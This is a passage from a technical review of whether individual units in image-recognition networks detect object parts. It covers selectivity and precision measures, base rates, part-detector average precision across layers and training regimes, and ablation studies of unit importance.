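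The unit looks worse at the threshold with the highest informedness than at many others. Informedness gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of the false-positive rate. Here the first is about 12 monarchs and the second about 7,200 other images, so maximizing informedness lets in a very large number of wrong images to gain a few more monarchs. A stricter threshold would give higher precision and lower recall, but no threshold made any of the tested units both reliable and complete. Even the best unit found only 8% of the images in its class before the first image from another class appeared.

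Most units don't look like object detectors even in the images that activate them most strongly. On average, the most common class accounts for only 9.6% of a unit's top 100 images in the last convolutional layer, and for 12.1% and 15.4% in the two fully connected layers. Researchers who show only the top images of their most striking units are therefore selecting both the units and the images.

### Other measures of the same units

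Including every image in a measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another common measure of selectivity compares a unit's average activation for one class, μ, with its average for all other images, ν:

selectivity = (μ − ν) / (μ + ν)

Unit fc6.1199 scores 0.92. Its average activation for monarchs is 39, so its average for other images must be about 1.6. This is a large difference, but the averages don't show that some monarchs don't activate the unit at all and that tens of thousands of other images activate it strongly.

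The same measure can also give a unit nearly equal scores for unrelated classes. One unit in the second fully connected layer scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top 100 images is the orangutan, at 14%. Gale and colleagues use an artificial example to show that a unit can get a perfect score by responding to one image of a class and nothing else. Lado (2025) compares measures for identifying units that respond to faces and notes that it remains unclear how consistent these measures are.

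Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. In each of three networks, they took the unit with the highest overlap score for buses and looked at the 60 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. Buses made up 53% of these photographs for a VGG-16 trained on scenes, 27% for a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, and none for a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Yet buses produced an average activation of 72.5 in that last unit, compared with 22.8 for other images. Its association with buses is real, if weak, but the top images do not show it because something else activates the unit more strongly.

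Some researchers also generate images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues made 100 of these for each of about 3,300 units and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the neurons in the output layer, where training assigns each neuron a class. The same was true for only 4.3% of filters in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of units in the first fully connected layer. Even when the volunteers agreed that a convolutional filter's images showed an object, the object they named matched the class of the filter's top-activating photograph only about a third of the time.

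### The effect of rarity

Unit fc6.1199 has such low precision at high recall partly because monarchs are rare, appearing in only one in 581 of the photographs. With so few targets, even a detector that rarely responds to the wrong image can make more wrong detections than right ones.

Suppose a unit exceeds its threshold for 95% of monarchs and only 5% of other images. It finds 1,179 of the 1,241 monarchs. But 5% of the remaining 720,295 images is 36,015, so only about 3% of its detections are monarchs. In general, if *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of images that contain the target, also called the base rate, then

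precision = r*p* / (r*p* + f(1 − *p*))

The next table applies this formula to the same unit in collections with different base rates.

| Share of images that contain the target | Precision with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.17% (monarchs in ImageNet) | 3% |

To reach 50% precision on monarchs at the same recall, the unit would need a false-positive rate of about 0.16%, roughly 30 times lower than its actual rate.

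Precision therefore depends on both the filter and the collection, as the cow-head detector also showed. Comparing the precision of two detectors requires knowing the base rates, and the claim "this filter detects wheels" is incomplete unless it specifies the collection.

A unit with low precision on a rare target can still be informative. If 1.3% of the images above a threshold show monarchs, an image above it is more than seven times as likely to show a monarch as one chosen at random. That is useful evidence for a later layer that draws on thousands of units, but it doesn't justify calling the unit a monarch detector.

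Gale and colleagues consider the meaning of "detector" partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a unit might reasonably count as one if, at a single threshold, it has more hits than misses (recall above 50%) and more hits than false alarms (precision above 50%). This standard would add a limit on false positives to the recall requirement of instance coverage.

AlexNet's part detectors can be roughly compared with this standard. Under PASCAL's way of averaging, a detector with more than 50% precision at more than 50% recall must have an AP above 25, so the car door detector, at 24.0, fails. A detector with an AP above 75 must pass, and one between 25 and 75 may pass or fail, depending on the shape of its precision-recall curve. The bicycle wheel filters have an AP of 63.2 and find about 80% of the wheels. They would fail only if precision were almost perfect for the first half of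 the wheels and then suddenly dropped to 50%, which is very unlikely.

### A good wheel detector would fail these tests

Agrawal et al. and the Bristol group both tested units against whole object classes. A unit that responds to a part shared by many classes would do badly on such a test, however well it detected the part.

A unit that responded to every wheel and nothing else would be a perfect part detector. If wheels appeared in 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the same number of photographs in each, and someone tested the unit as a detector of school buses, its recall would be 100%, but 97.5% of its detections would be wrong. Those figures are close to the ones for fc6.1199 at its threshold of highest informedness. The wheel unit's top images, though, would probably come from many classes instead of one.

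Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that some of the filters their genetic algorithm selected worked well for equivalent parts of different objects, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. The filters that Agrawal and colleagues found for bicycles could also be wheel filters that score well because wheels are prominent in pictures of bicycles. A test that uses only object labels can't distinguish a wheel filter from a bicycle filter.

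Gale and colleagues accept part of this point. They think some units respond to unidentified features only loosely connected to any one class, and that fc6.1199 responds to features more common in monarchs than in other classes. The unit might be an excellent detector of one of those features, such as a particular pattern on the wing. Their results show only that it isn't a good detector of monarchs.

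This reply doesn't make top images more reliable. Someone who thinks the unit detects a wing pattern still has to mark the pattern in a representative set of photographs and count the hits and misses, which includes checking whether the pattern is absent from the 72 recognisable monarchs with zero activation. The reply also doesn't apply to the AP test of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, which used part labels from the start and in which most parts still fell below the threshold.

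### Explaining weaker activations

Researchers have recently tried to describe what a unit does over more of its activation range. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to evaluate automatically generated descriptions of units. Each worker saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that showed the described concept.

Even the best methods produced descriptions that had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations, so the descriptions accounted for about 4% of the variation in those activations (the square of 0.2). Newer methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the newer methods' reliance on the images that activate a unit most strongly, which makes their descriptions too specific. For instance, a method that saw only the top 60 images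 for fc6.1199 would probably write "monarch butterfly", although the unit responds to far more than that.

Compositional explanations describe a unit with a logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". Like Network Dissection, the method selects the description with the highest intersection over union (IoU). Researchers can divide all of a unit's activations into ranges, instead of keeping only the strongest, and find a separate formula for each range. A unit might then have one description for its strong responses to wheels and another for its weaker responses to round signs and clocks.

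*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* reports results for 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. An algorithm sorted each filter's activations into five ranges, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range. The table gives the average scores based on outlines drawn by people.

| Range of activations | IoU | Pixel precision | Pixel recall |
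|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 35% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 23% | 14% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 18% | 14% |

The overlap is best for the weakest activations and worst for the strongest, but this may be because weak activations usually cover much more of an image, and large regions overlap more by chance. If a range of activations and a formula are unrelated but each cover a third of the pixels, precision and recall will both be 33% and the IoU will be 0.20, close to the scores for the weakest range. The strongest activations cover less of the image, so a precision of 18% may be much further above chance.

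The scores for the strongest range are still low. On average, about four fifths of the activated pixels lie outside the regions that the best formula describes, even though the formula can combine three concepts. Some of these pixels fall outside because the feature map is coarse, which also affects Network Dissection. But the range includes far more than a filter's top ten or 60 images, and its low precision is consistent with the rapid decline seen in the butterfly unit.

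Outlines from a segmentation model that can mark any concept the user names give similar results for this range, with an IoU of 0.079 and a precision of 21%. With such a model, a researcher could add parts such as "door handle" or "bicycle hub" to the list without outlining thousands of examples by hand. However, any errors in the model's outlines would affect the filter's score.

The formulas aren't always the best available. With hundreds of concepts, there are far too many combinations to check, so researchers normally use beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. It may miss an excellent combination whose first concept looks mediocre alone. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) developed a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU under the usual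 restrictions on its form. They found that when concepts overlapped, so that one pixel could have several labels, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best ones. Part labels usually overlap, since a pixel on a wheel normally also belongs to a car or a bicycle.

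## Why do some parts gain detectors and others not?

In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection, filter combinations detect a cat's head with an average precision (AP) of 59.1 and its eye with an AP of 5.6. The head is much larger than the eye, and it may also be more useful for recognising a cat. Size and usefulness both correlate with AP, but they correlate even more strongly with each other, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The layer and the network's training also affect AP.

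### Large parts score higher

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 between a part's AP and its size relative to the object. Size therefore accounts for about half the variation in AP (0.7² = 0.49). Torsos score from 42.7 for people to 85.4 for sheep, and heads from 27.7 for horses to 59.1 for cats. No animal's tail scores above 12, and a horse's eye scores zero.

Wheels are the best-known exception, since they score well without being especially large. But even among wheels, AP is higher where the wheel takes up more of the object. Wheel AP is 63.7 for motorbikes and 63.2 for bicycles, whose wheels fill much of the crop, compared with 39.4 for cars and 22.7 for buses.

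Part of this pattern comes from the test, because coarse feature maps make it hard to place a box accurately on a small part. Under the overlap rule, a box can be off by 34 pixels for a wheel 80 pixels wide, but by only 9 pixels for an eye 20 pixels wide. Those 9 pixels are about half the width of one cell in AlexNet's final maps.

The scores for VGG16, the deeper network, suggest that some small parts do have filters, but in earlier layers. The table gives the AP of the best filter combination in the last layer of each of VGG16's final three blocks, after fine-tuning for object detection. The feature maps shrink from 56 by 56 cells in block 3 to 28 by 28 in block 4 and 14 by 14 in block 5.

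| Part | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, head | 28.6 | 48.7 | 61.2 |
| Cat, ear | 6.5 | 25.9 | 16.2 |
| Cat, eye | 20.9 | 23.8 | 2.7 |
| Dog, eye | 16.2 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Dog, paw | 2.2 | 17.3 | 5.6 |

In VGG16, cats' eyes score nearly as high in block 4 as car doors do in AlexNet, but they score so low in the last layer that testing only that layer would suggest the network had learned almost nothing about them. None of the small parts in the table reaches 30 in any block, so their detectors are still weak. But the correlation between size and AP would probably be lower if each part's score came from its best layer.

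Coarse maps are only part of the explanation. AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth layers all have 13-by-13 maps, yet the average precision for a cat's eye falls from 10.8 in the third layer to 5.6 in the fifth. Filters in deeper layers draw on a wider region of the image, so they may respond to the whole face instead of the eye.

Resolution also matters in vision transformers. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (*Two Global Crops Suffice*, 2026) tested transformers on matching the same point, such as a particular ear, in photographs of two different animals. Reducing the image patches from 16 to 14 pixels on a side raised matching accuracy from 42.5% to 47.3%, while whole-image classification accuracy barely changed (80.4% to 80.7%).

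Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) offer a likely reason in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*. They examined more than 26,000 patches and found that those crossing the boundary between two parts had less distinct features, which were harder to assign to either part. A small part has few patches entirely inside it, and a part narrower than a patch has none.

### Does the network learn the parts it needs?

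Training rewards a network for naming the object, so it might develop detectors for the parts that help most with naming it. To measure how much a part helps, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out its pixels and recorded how far the network's score for the correct object fell, averaged over all images of the object class. If blacking out the wheels lowers the score for "bicycle" more than blacking out the saddle does, the wheels count as more useful.

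Usefulness in this sense correlates with AP at 0.65, which seems to support the idea. But it correlates more strongly with size, at 0.87, which is unsurprising because blacking out a torso removes far more of the animal than blacking out an eye.

If usefulness and AP were related only through size, we would expect a correlation between them of about 0.87 × 0.70 = 0.61. The actual figure is 0.65, so there is little left for usefulness to explain. A partial correlation measures this remainder by estimating how closely two quantities are related among parts of the same size. With *u* for usefulness, *a* for AP and *s* for size, the calculation is

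r(u, a | s) = (r(u, a) − r(u, s) r(a, s)) / √[(1 − r(u, s)²)(1 − r(a, s)²)]

= (0.65 − 0.87 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.70²)]

= 0.041 / 0.352 ≈ 0.12

The published 0.7 could be rounded from anything between 0.65 and 0.75, so the partial correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.23. Even without rounding, a partial correlation of 0.12 across 105 independent parts would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.31, and the real interval is probably wider because parts of the same animal aren't independent. If the figures are exact, adding usefulness to size would raise the share of variation explained from 49.0% to 49.7%.

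The same formula gives a partial correlation of 0.36 between size and AP when usefulness is held fixed. Size therefore predicts AP better than usefulness does, but this doesn't show that size is the cause. Few parts are small and useful or large and useless, so the data provide little evidence about which property matters. Size is also easy to measure accurately, while the blackout test measures usefulness only roughly, and a property measured with more noise tends to look less important than it is.

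Blacking out a part leaves its outline visible, which is one source of error. A blacked-out wheel is still a dark disc in the right place, so the network may recognise it as a wheel, and the test would then underestimate how useful wheels are. In other cases the test may overestimate a part's usefulness, because a large black shape is unlike anything the network saw in training and could lower the score for that reason alone. A better test would also black out a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere on the object and count only the difference between the two drops in score.

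The test also uses a different task from the one that formed most of the filters. It measures how much a part helps the network recognise the PASCAL object classes, such as dogs, but the network first learned to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A dog's muzzle could be essential for telling breeds apart but less important for telling a dog from a bus.

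Comparing parts of the same object gives better evidence that size alone doesn't determine which parts gain detectors. A car's wheel is smaller than its door but has an AP of 39.4, compared with 24.0 for the door. A person's head has an AP of 58.2, compared with 13.2 for arms and 10.7 for legs, although an arm or leg is often at least as large as a head in a photograph.

These comparisons fit the idea that networks learn useful parts, but they also fit the simpler idea that networks learn parts that look much the same from one photograph to the next. Wheels are round and rigid, and heads keep their shape. Arms and legs bend, and a car door is often the same colour as the panels around it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the dog's tail is difficult partly because its size and proportions vary so much. Nobody seems to have measured how consistent each of the 105 parts looks across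 photographs, so we can't tell whether consistency predicts AP better than size does.

Wings are a less convincing example. The first version of the paper mentions bird wings, along with vehicle wheels, as parts that the filters cover because they are distinctive. But wings have an AP of 16.0, well below the threshold of 30.

### When do detectors appear in the sequence of layers?

The mAP over all 105 parts rises from 9.6 in AlexNet's first layer to 24.2 in its fifth. Combining filters adds 0.6 points in the first layer but 5.2 in the fifth, so the deeper layers have more filters that complement each other. The next table gives the AP of the best combination in each layer for six parts.

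| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, body | 73.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| Bicycle, wheel | 14.9 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Car, wheel | 3.5 | 12.7 | 31.5 | 34.8 | 39.4 |
| Person, head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Cat, ear | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Cat, eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

Bicycle wheels pass the threshold of 30 in the second layer, but human heads don't pass until the third. A wheel is a simple shape, so a filter that responds to a curve may be enough to find one, especially with a regressor to adjust the box. A head combines hair, skin and facial features, so detecting it probably requires several layers of processing.

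Parts appear in later layers when people inspect the filters than when the AP test is used. Zhou and colleagues counted the units that human raters could interpret in an AlexNet trained on scenes, and sorted them by type. Their longer account of Network Dissection lists no part units in the first two layers, 13 in the third, 17 in the fourth and 16 in the fifth. The fifth layer has fewer units than the fourth, so part units still rise as a share of all units in the layer, from 4% to 6%.

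The two results are compatible. A second-layer filter could respond to any strong curve, so a rater would label it a curve detector rather than a wheel detector. But in a photograph cropped to a bicycle, most strong curves may belong to the wheels.

### Objects, scenes and deeper networks

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained differently. The table gives the mAP of the filter combinations in each network's last convolutional layer.

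| Network | Training | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet objects, then object detection | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet objects | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | PASCAL photographs only, from random weights | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | scenes | 18.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet objects, then object detection | 26.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet objects | 22.1 |

The first version of the paper concludes that neither a network's depth nor its training seems to affect the emergence of parts significantly, but the final version concludes that both do. The change is understandable, because the first version compared only three networks (the two AlexNets trained on ImageNet objects and the VGG16 fine-tuned for detection), and their scores are within three points of each other. The final version added networks with more varied training, including the two that score about 18.

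The final version's conclusion is well supported for training but not for depth. With the same architecture, training on scenes instead of objects lowers the score by about five points. VGG16 scores 1.9 points higher than AlexNet when both are fine-tuned for detection, but 1.1 points lower when both are trained only on ImageNet. VGG16's last layer also has twice as many filters for the genetic algorithm to choose from, which should favour it. Different training runs of the same network might produce differences this small, so these figures don't establish that deeper networks have better part detectors.

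The scene network may score lower because recognising a scene rarely requires telling a cow's head from its torso. Its training images may also have included few large, clear pictures of the animals in the test. The network trained only on PASCAL photographs had pictures of those animals, but only thousands of training images in total instead of more than a million. Its low score suggests that the amount of training data matters too.

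Network Dissection found more unique detectors in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet objects. This seems to contradict the result for scenes, but the total includes every type of concept, and object detectors probably account for much of the difference. A scene contains many objects, so a network can recognise a bedroom by detecting a bed and a lamp. To recognise one large object, it has to rely more on the object's parts. The earlier study, in which workers named the theme of each unit's top images, supports this explanation, since the network trained on objects had more part units and the one trained on scenes had more object units.

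Retraining a network on a different task also changes what its units detect. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two others switched from detecting dogs to detecting horses and cows, which often appear in pictures of pastures. Most of the units that changed labels still responded to a similar shape, texture or colour. Network Dissection gives each unit only one label, so some of these units may have changed less than their labels did.

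### Training choices that change the detectors

Bau and colleagues tracked the units of an AlexNet as it trained on scenes. Part and object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. The researchers found no sign that units in the last convolutional layer became texture detectors before becoming part detectors.

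Three networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors, so the totals don't depend much on luck. Two common training techniques had larger effects:

- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The network trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.
- Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training. Adding it greatly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

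Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to mix information across units. The network could then contain just as much information about wheels without a single unit that responds to them. Their results cover all types of concept, so the effect on parts alone could differ.

The number of units also matters. When Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, many more detectors appeared, with almost no change in accuracy. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Some parts may therefore lack a detector in AlexNet because the layer has too few units, but this can't explain all the missing detectors.

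Neither batch normalisation nor the wider layer changed accuracy by more than about half a percentage point, yet both substantially changed the number of detectors. A network can evidently recognise images about equally well with many detectors or few. Usefulness therefore does not fully explain why a particular part gains a detector, because a part can be useful to the network without having its own unit.

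Bau and colleagues also examined self-supervised networks, which are trained without human labels. Each learned a task generated automatically from its training data, such as colouring a black-and-white photograph or putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. Most of these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Some part detectors appeared, including human-head detectors in the puzzle-solving and colouring networks. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

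### Newer networks

Recent studies rarely count part detectors in the same way, but several offer evidence about why they appear. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the convolutional network ResNet50 in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The more extensively trained version had more neurons for animals and fewer for parts of animals, so longer training may replace some part detectors with detectors for whole animals. However, the method labels each neuron by the images that activate it most strongly, so a neuron that responds to many kinds of leg could change its label even if its weaker responses barely changed.

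Labels for newer convolutional networks may also be less reliable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes labelling the same neurons repeatedly, using a different random sample of images each time. Network Dissection's labels varied more for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, than for ResNet50 or a vision transformer. A difference in part counts between ConvNeXt and an older network could therefore come partly from unstable labels.

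The largest change since 2017 is in self-supervised learning. DINO, a self-supervised method, trains vision transformers to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. According to *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), the attention maps of these networks, which show how strongly each image patch draws on the others, contain explicit information about objects and their parts. This information is less prominent in networks trained for classification. The earlier finding that self-supervised networks mostly detect textures may therefore apply only to the tasks and networks used at the time.

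Sunagad and colleagues retrained such transformers with different parts of the method removed and measured how well each version matched points between different animals or objects.

| Training | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Full method (DINOv2) | 42.5% |
| Two large crops of the same photograph | 31.2% |
| The same crop with different colours | 20.1% |
| Crops from two photographs of the same class | 7.3% |
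| Predicting hidden patches only | 6.8% |

Most of the ability to match parts comes from comparing two differently framed views of one photograph. Predicting hidden patches helps when the network also compares views, but does almost nothing alone. Adding eight small crops to the two large ones raised classification accuracy from 72.4% to 79.1%, but matching accuracy only from 31.2% to 32.0%. A network can therefore get better at classifying images without getting much better at matching parts. These scores use all the features of each patch together, so they don't show whether any single unit detects a part.

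Single units may be less specialised in self-supervised networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a transformer of the same design trained on labelled images. For 11 of 12 broad categories, such as cats and furniture, the label-trained network had more individual features that could separate the category from other images moderately well. For cats, it had 48 such features and DINOv2 had 26. The categories don't include parts, but if the same is true of wheels and ears, counting single-unit detectors would underestimate what self-supervised networks have learned about them.

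Newer self-supervised networks don't always do better. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and DINOv3 are far worse than the original DINO at separating whole objects from their backgrounds when researchers group patches by similarity. A small set of directions in the features dominates the similarity scores. Reducing the influence of those directions raised a small DINOv2 model's score on one video test from 23.7% to 69.6% without changing the information in the network.

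## Does the network rely on the filters that detect parts?

A filter can respond to every wheel in a set of photographs and still have almost no effect on the network's answers, because the later layers may give its activations little weight. Average precision (AP) and pixel overlap measure only the response. Freiesleben argues that a piece of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

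To test whether the network uses a filter, researchers run the same photograph of a bicycle through it twice, once normally and once with every value in the filter's feature map set to zero. In the second run, the later layers receive what they would get if the filter had found nothing in the image. If the score for "bicycle" falls, the network was using that filter to recognise the bicycle. Blacking out the wheels in the photograph would test whether the network uses the wheels, regardless of which filters respond to them.

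### About nine filters per class

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed each of the 256 layer-5 filters of their fine-tuned AlexNet in turn. For every filter *j* and object class, they calculated the mean drop in the network's score for that class:

δⱼ = (1/|I|) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ)

I is the set of images of the class, |I| is the number of images in it, sᵢ is the normal score for image *i*, and sᵢʲ is the score without filter *j*. For example, if removing a filter lowers the scores of three bicycle photographs by 20, 2 and 8, its δ for bicycles is 10.

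The researchers call a filter discriminative for a class if its drop δⱼ is greater than 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the 256 drops for that class. On average, about 9 filters per class meet this threshold. In one test they removed all of a class's discriminative filters at once, and in another they removed all the other filters.

| Filters removed | Mean drop in score | Score that remains |
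|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.2 |
| The discriminative filters (about 9) | 48.6 | 20.6 |
| All the others (about 247) | 28.8 | 40.4 |

The count of nine depends partly on the threshold. If the 256 drops were just noise that followed a bell curve around zero, about 6 would still exceed 2σ. The joint removals are better evidence that a few filters matter, since removing the nine together lowers the score more than removing the other 247. The two drops add up to 77.4, which is more than the original score, so some of the score probably depends on filters from both groups.

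Across the 16 classes, 105 different filters are discriminative for at least one class (the number of annotated parts is also 105, by coincidence). If each class's nine filters were drawn at random, we would expect about 112 different ones. The classes therefore share roughly as many filters as they would by chance, and a filter that matters for one class can easily matter for another. In the first version of the paper, where the total was 104, the researchers concluded instead that classes share very few of these filters.

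### 40% or 60%?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues checked whether the discriminative filters detect parts using the answers of the judges who had looked at each filter's ten strongest images within a class.

| What the filter's ten images had in common | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as half of a part | 10% | 30% |
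| Nothing the judge could identify | 78% | 18% |

(The published shares for discriminative filters add up to 92%.)

The researchers conclude that the network uses semantic parts as powerful cues for recognising objects. The most discriminative filters for cats respond mostly to the head, those for horses mostly to the body and legs, and those for bicycles to the wheels. Other discriminative filters respond to regions that have no simple name, such as the bottom of a bicycle wheel or a bird's wing and tail together.

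The difference between 7% and 40% is large, but some of it may only reflect how active the filters are on the class. A filter that is almost inactive on photographs of cars can't be discriminative for cars, because setting its feature map to zero changes very little. Its ten strongest car images are also less likely to have anything in common. Many of the 256 filters could fail both tests for this reason. A fairer comparison would use filters that are about equally active on the class.

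The same figures show that most part filters are not discriminative. If 7% of the filters match a part, each class has about 18 part filters, and only about 4 of them pass the 2σ threshold. Removing any one of the other 14 lowers the network's score by less than the threshold.

The first version of the paper reports that a higher share of the discriminative filters detect a part, about 60% (5.5 out of 9). That version used almost the same discriminative filters but called a filter semantic if its AP for some part exceeded 30. This rule accepts filters for torsos and the sides of vehicles, which the judges rarely named as parts. For cars, the same two filters counted for both the left and right sides, and one of them also counted for the wheel.

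The 60% is also harder to interpret because the 7% is not a suitable comparison. Even a first-layer filter can exceed an AP of 30 for a large part such as a horse's torso, so many layer-5 filters may do so whether or not the network relies on them. The share of all filters that pass the AP test could therefore be well above 7%, and part detectors would then be less over-represented among the discriminative filters than the 60% suggests.

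### Twenty units and a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran similar experiments on the VGG-16 network trained on scenes. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked the units by how much the network's accuracy on a single scene class fell. They used training photographs for the ranking and other photographs to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so the results don't depend on picking units that happened to matter for a few images.

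Network Dissection had labelled the four units most important for ski resorts as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) and at choosing among all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%).

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
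| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the object detectors in this layer are not a by-product of training, because each is important to a specific set of classes.

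The remaining 492 units may still contain information about ski resorts even though accuracy is near 50%. Half of the images in this test show other scenes, so a network that never labeled an image "ski resort" would also score 50%. The later layers may be unable to use the remaining information without the missing units.

Units that ranked among the top four for many classes tended to have higher overlap scores with their labels. Units that were important to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. This would make sense for parts and common objects, since a wheel or a tree is useful for recognising many things. However, the published averages don't separate part units from object units, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about parts.

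### Do selective units matter?

Two years earlier, a different removal experiment had seemed to show that units with a clear speciality were no more important than others. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

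Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for its favourite class, using the formula that gave the butterfly unit fc6.1199 a score of 0.92. They then removed the unit and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its errors, rose over all the test images together. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for the digit network. It was −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, so removing selective units tended to do less harm, though almost all of this relationship came from the early layers. In ResNet-50, removing selective filters was no more damaging than removing unselective ones. They suggested that highly selective units might be harmful, and that studying such units to understand networks could be misleading.

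Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides large losses in individual classes. Removing a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

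Removing a waterfall unit similarly lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to wheels lowered accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part.

The largest drop in accuracy among hundreds of classes will exaggerate a unit's importance, because some class will do worse by chance. For ImageNet, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 50 test images per class, so a 10-point drop is only five photographs. As a control, they mixed the units of a layer together with a random rotation, removed one of the resulting directions and reversed the rotation. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a real unit did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

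They also confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy. Selectivity did predict the largest drop in accuracy on a single class. A unit's overlap with labelled concepts predicted this drop less well, perhaps because such units contribute to many classes. But for 39% of the units, a simple classifier that used the overlap scores correctly picked which of 365 classes would lose the most accuracy, in networks it was not trained on. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise describes some units as important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

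The two groups therefore disagree much less about the facts than about what makes a unit important. Someone shrinking a network can usually remove the bed unit without losing overall accuracy, but the unit is still needed to explain how the network recognises bedrooms. The choice of networks may also have contributed to the dispute. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet reduced how much removing one unit harmed accuracy on any single class.

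### Training without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that removal could not settle the question. It shows the effect of taking a unit away from a network that has learned to work with it, but not whether training had to produce such a unit in the first place. They therefore changed the training objective to

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

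where a negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 networks for each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the results included:

- With α = 0, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%.
- With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%.
- With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with α = 0.
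- With α = 5, which rewards selectivity, accuracy collapsed to about 25%.

On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its mean selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had merely moved the selectivity from single units into weighted combinations of units. The most selective combinations they could find also became less selective, although selectivity changed little in the last two convolutional layers.

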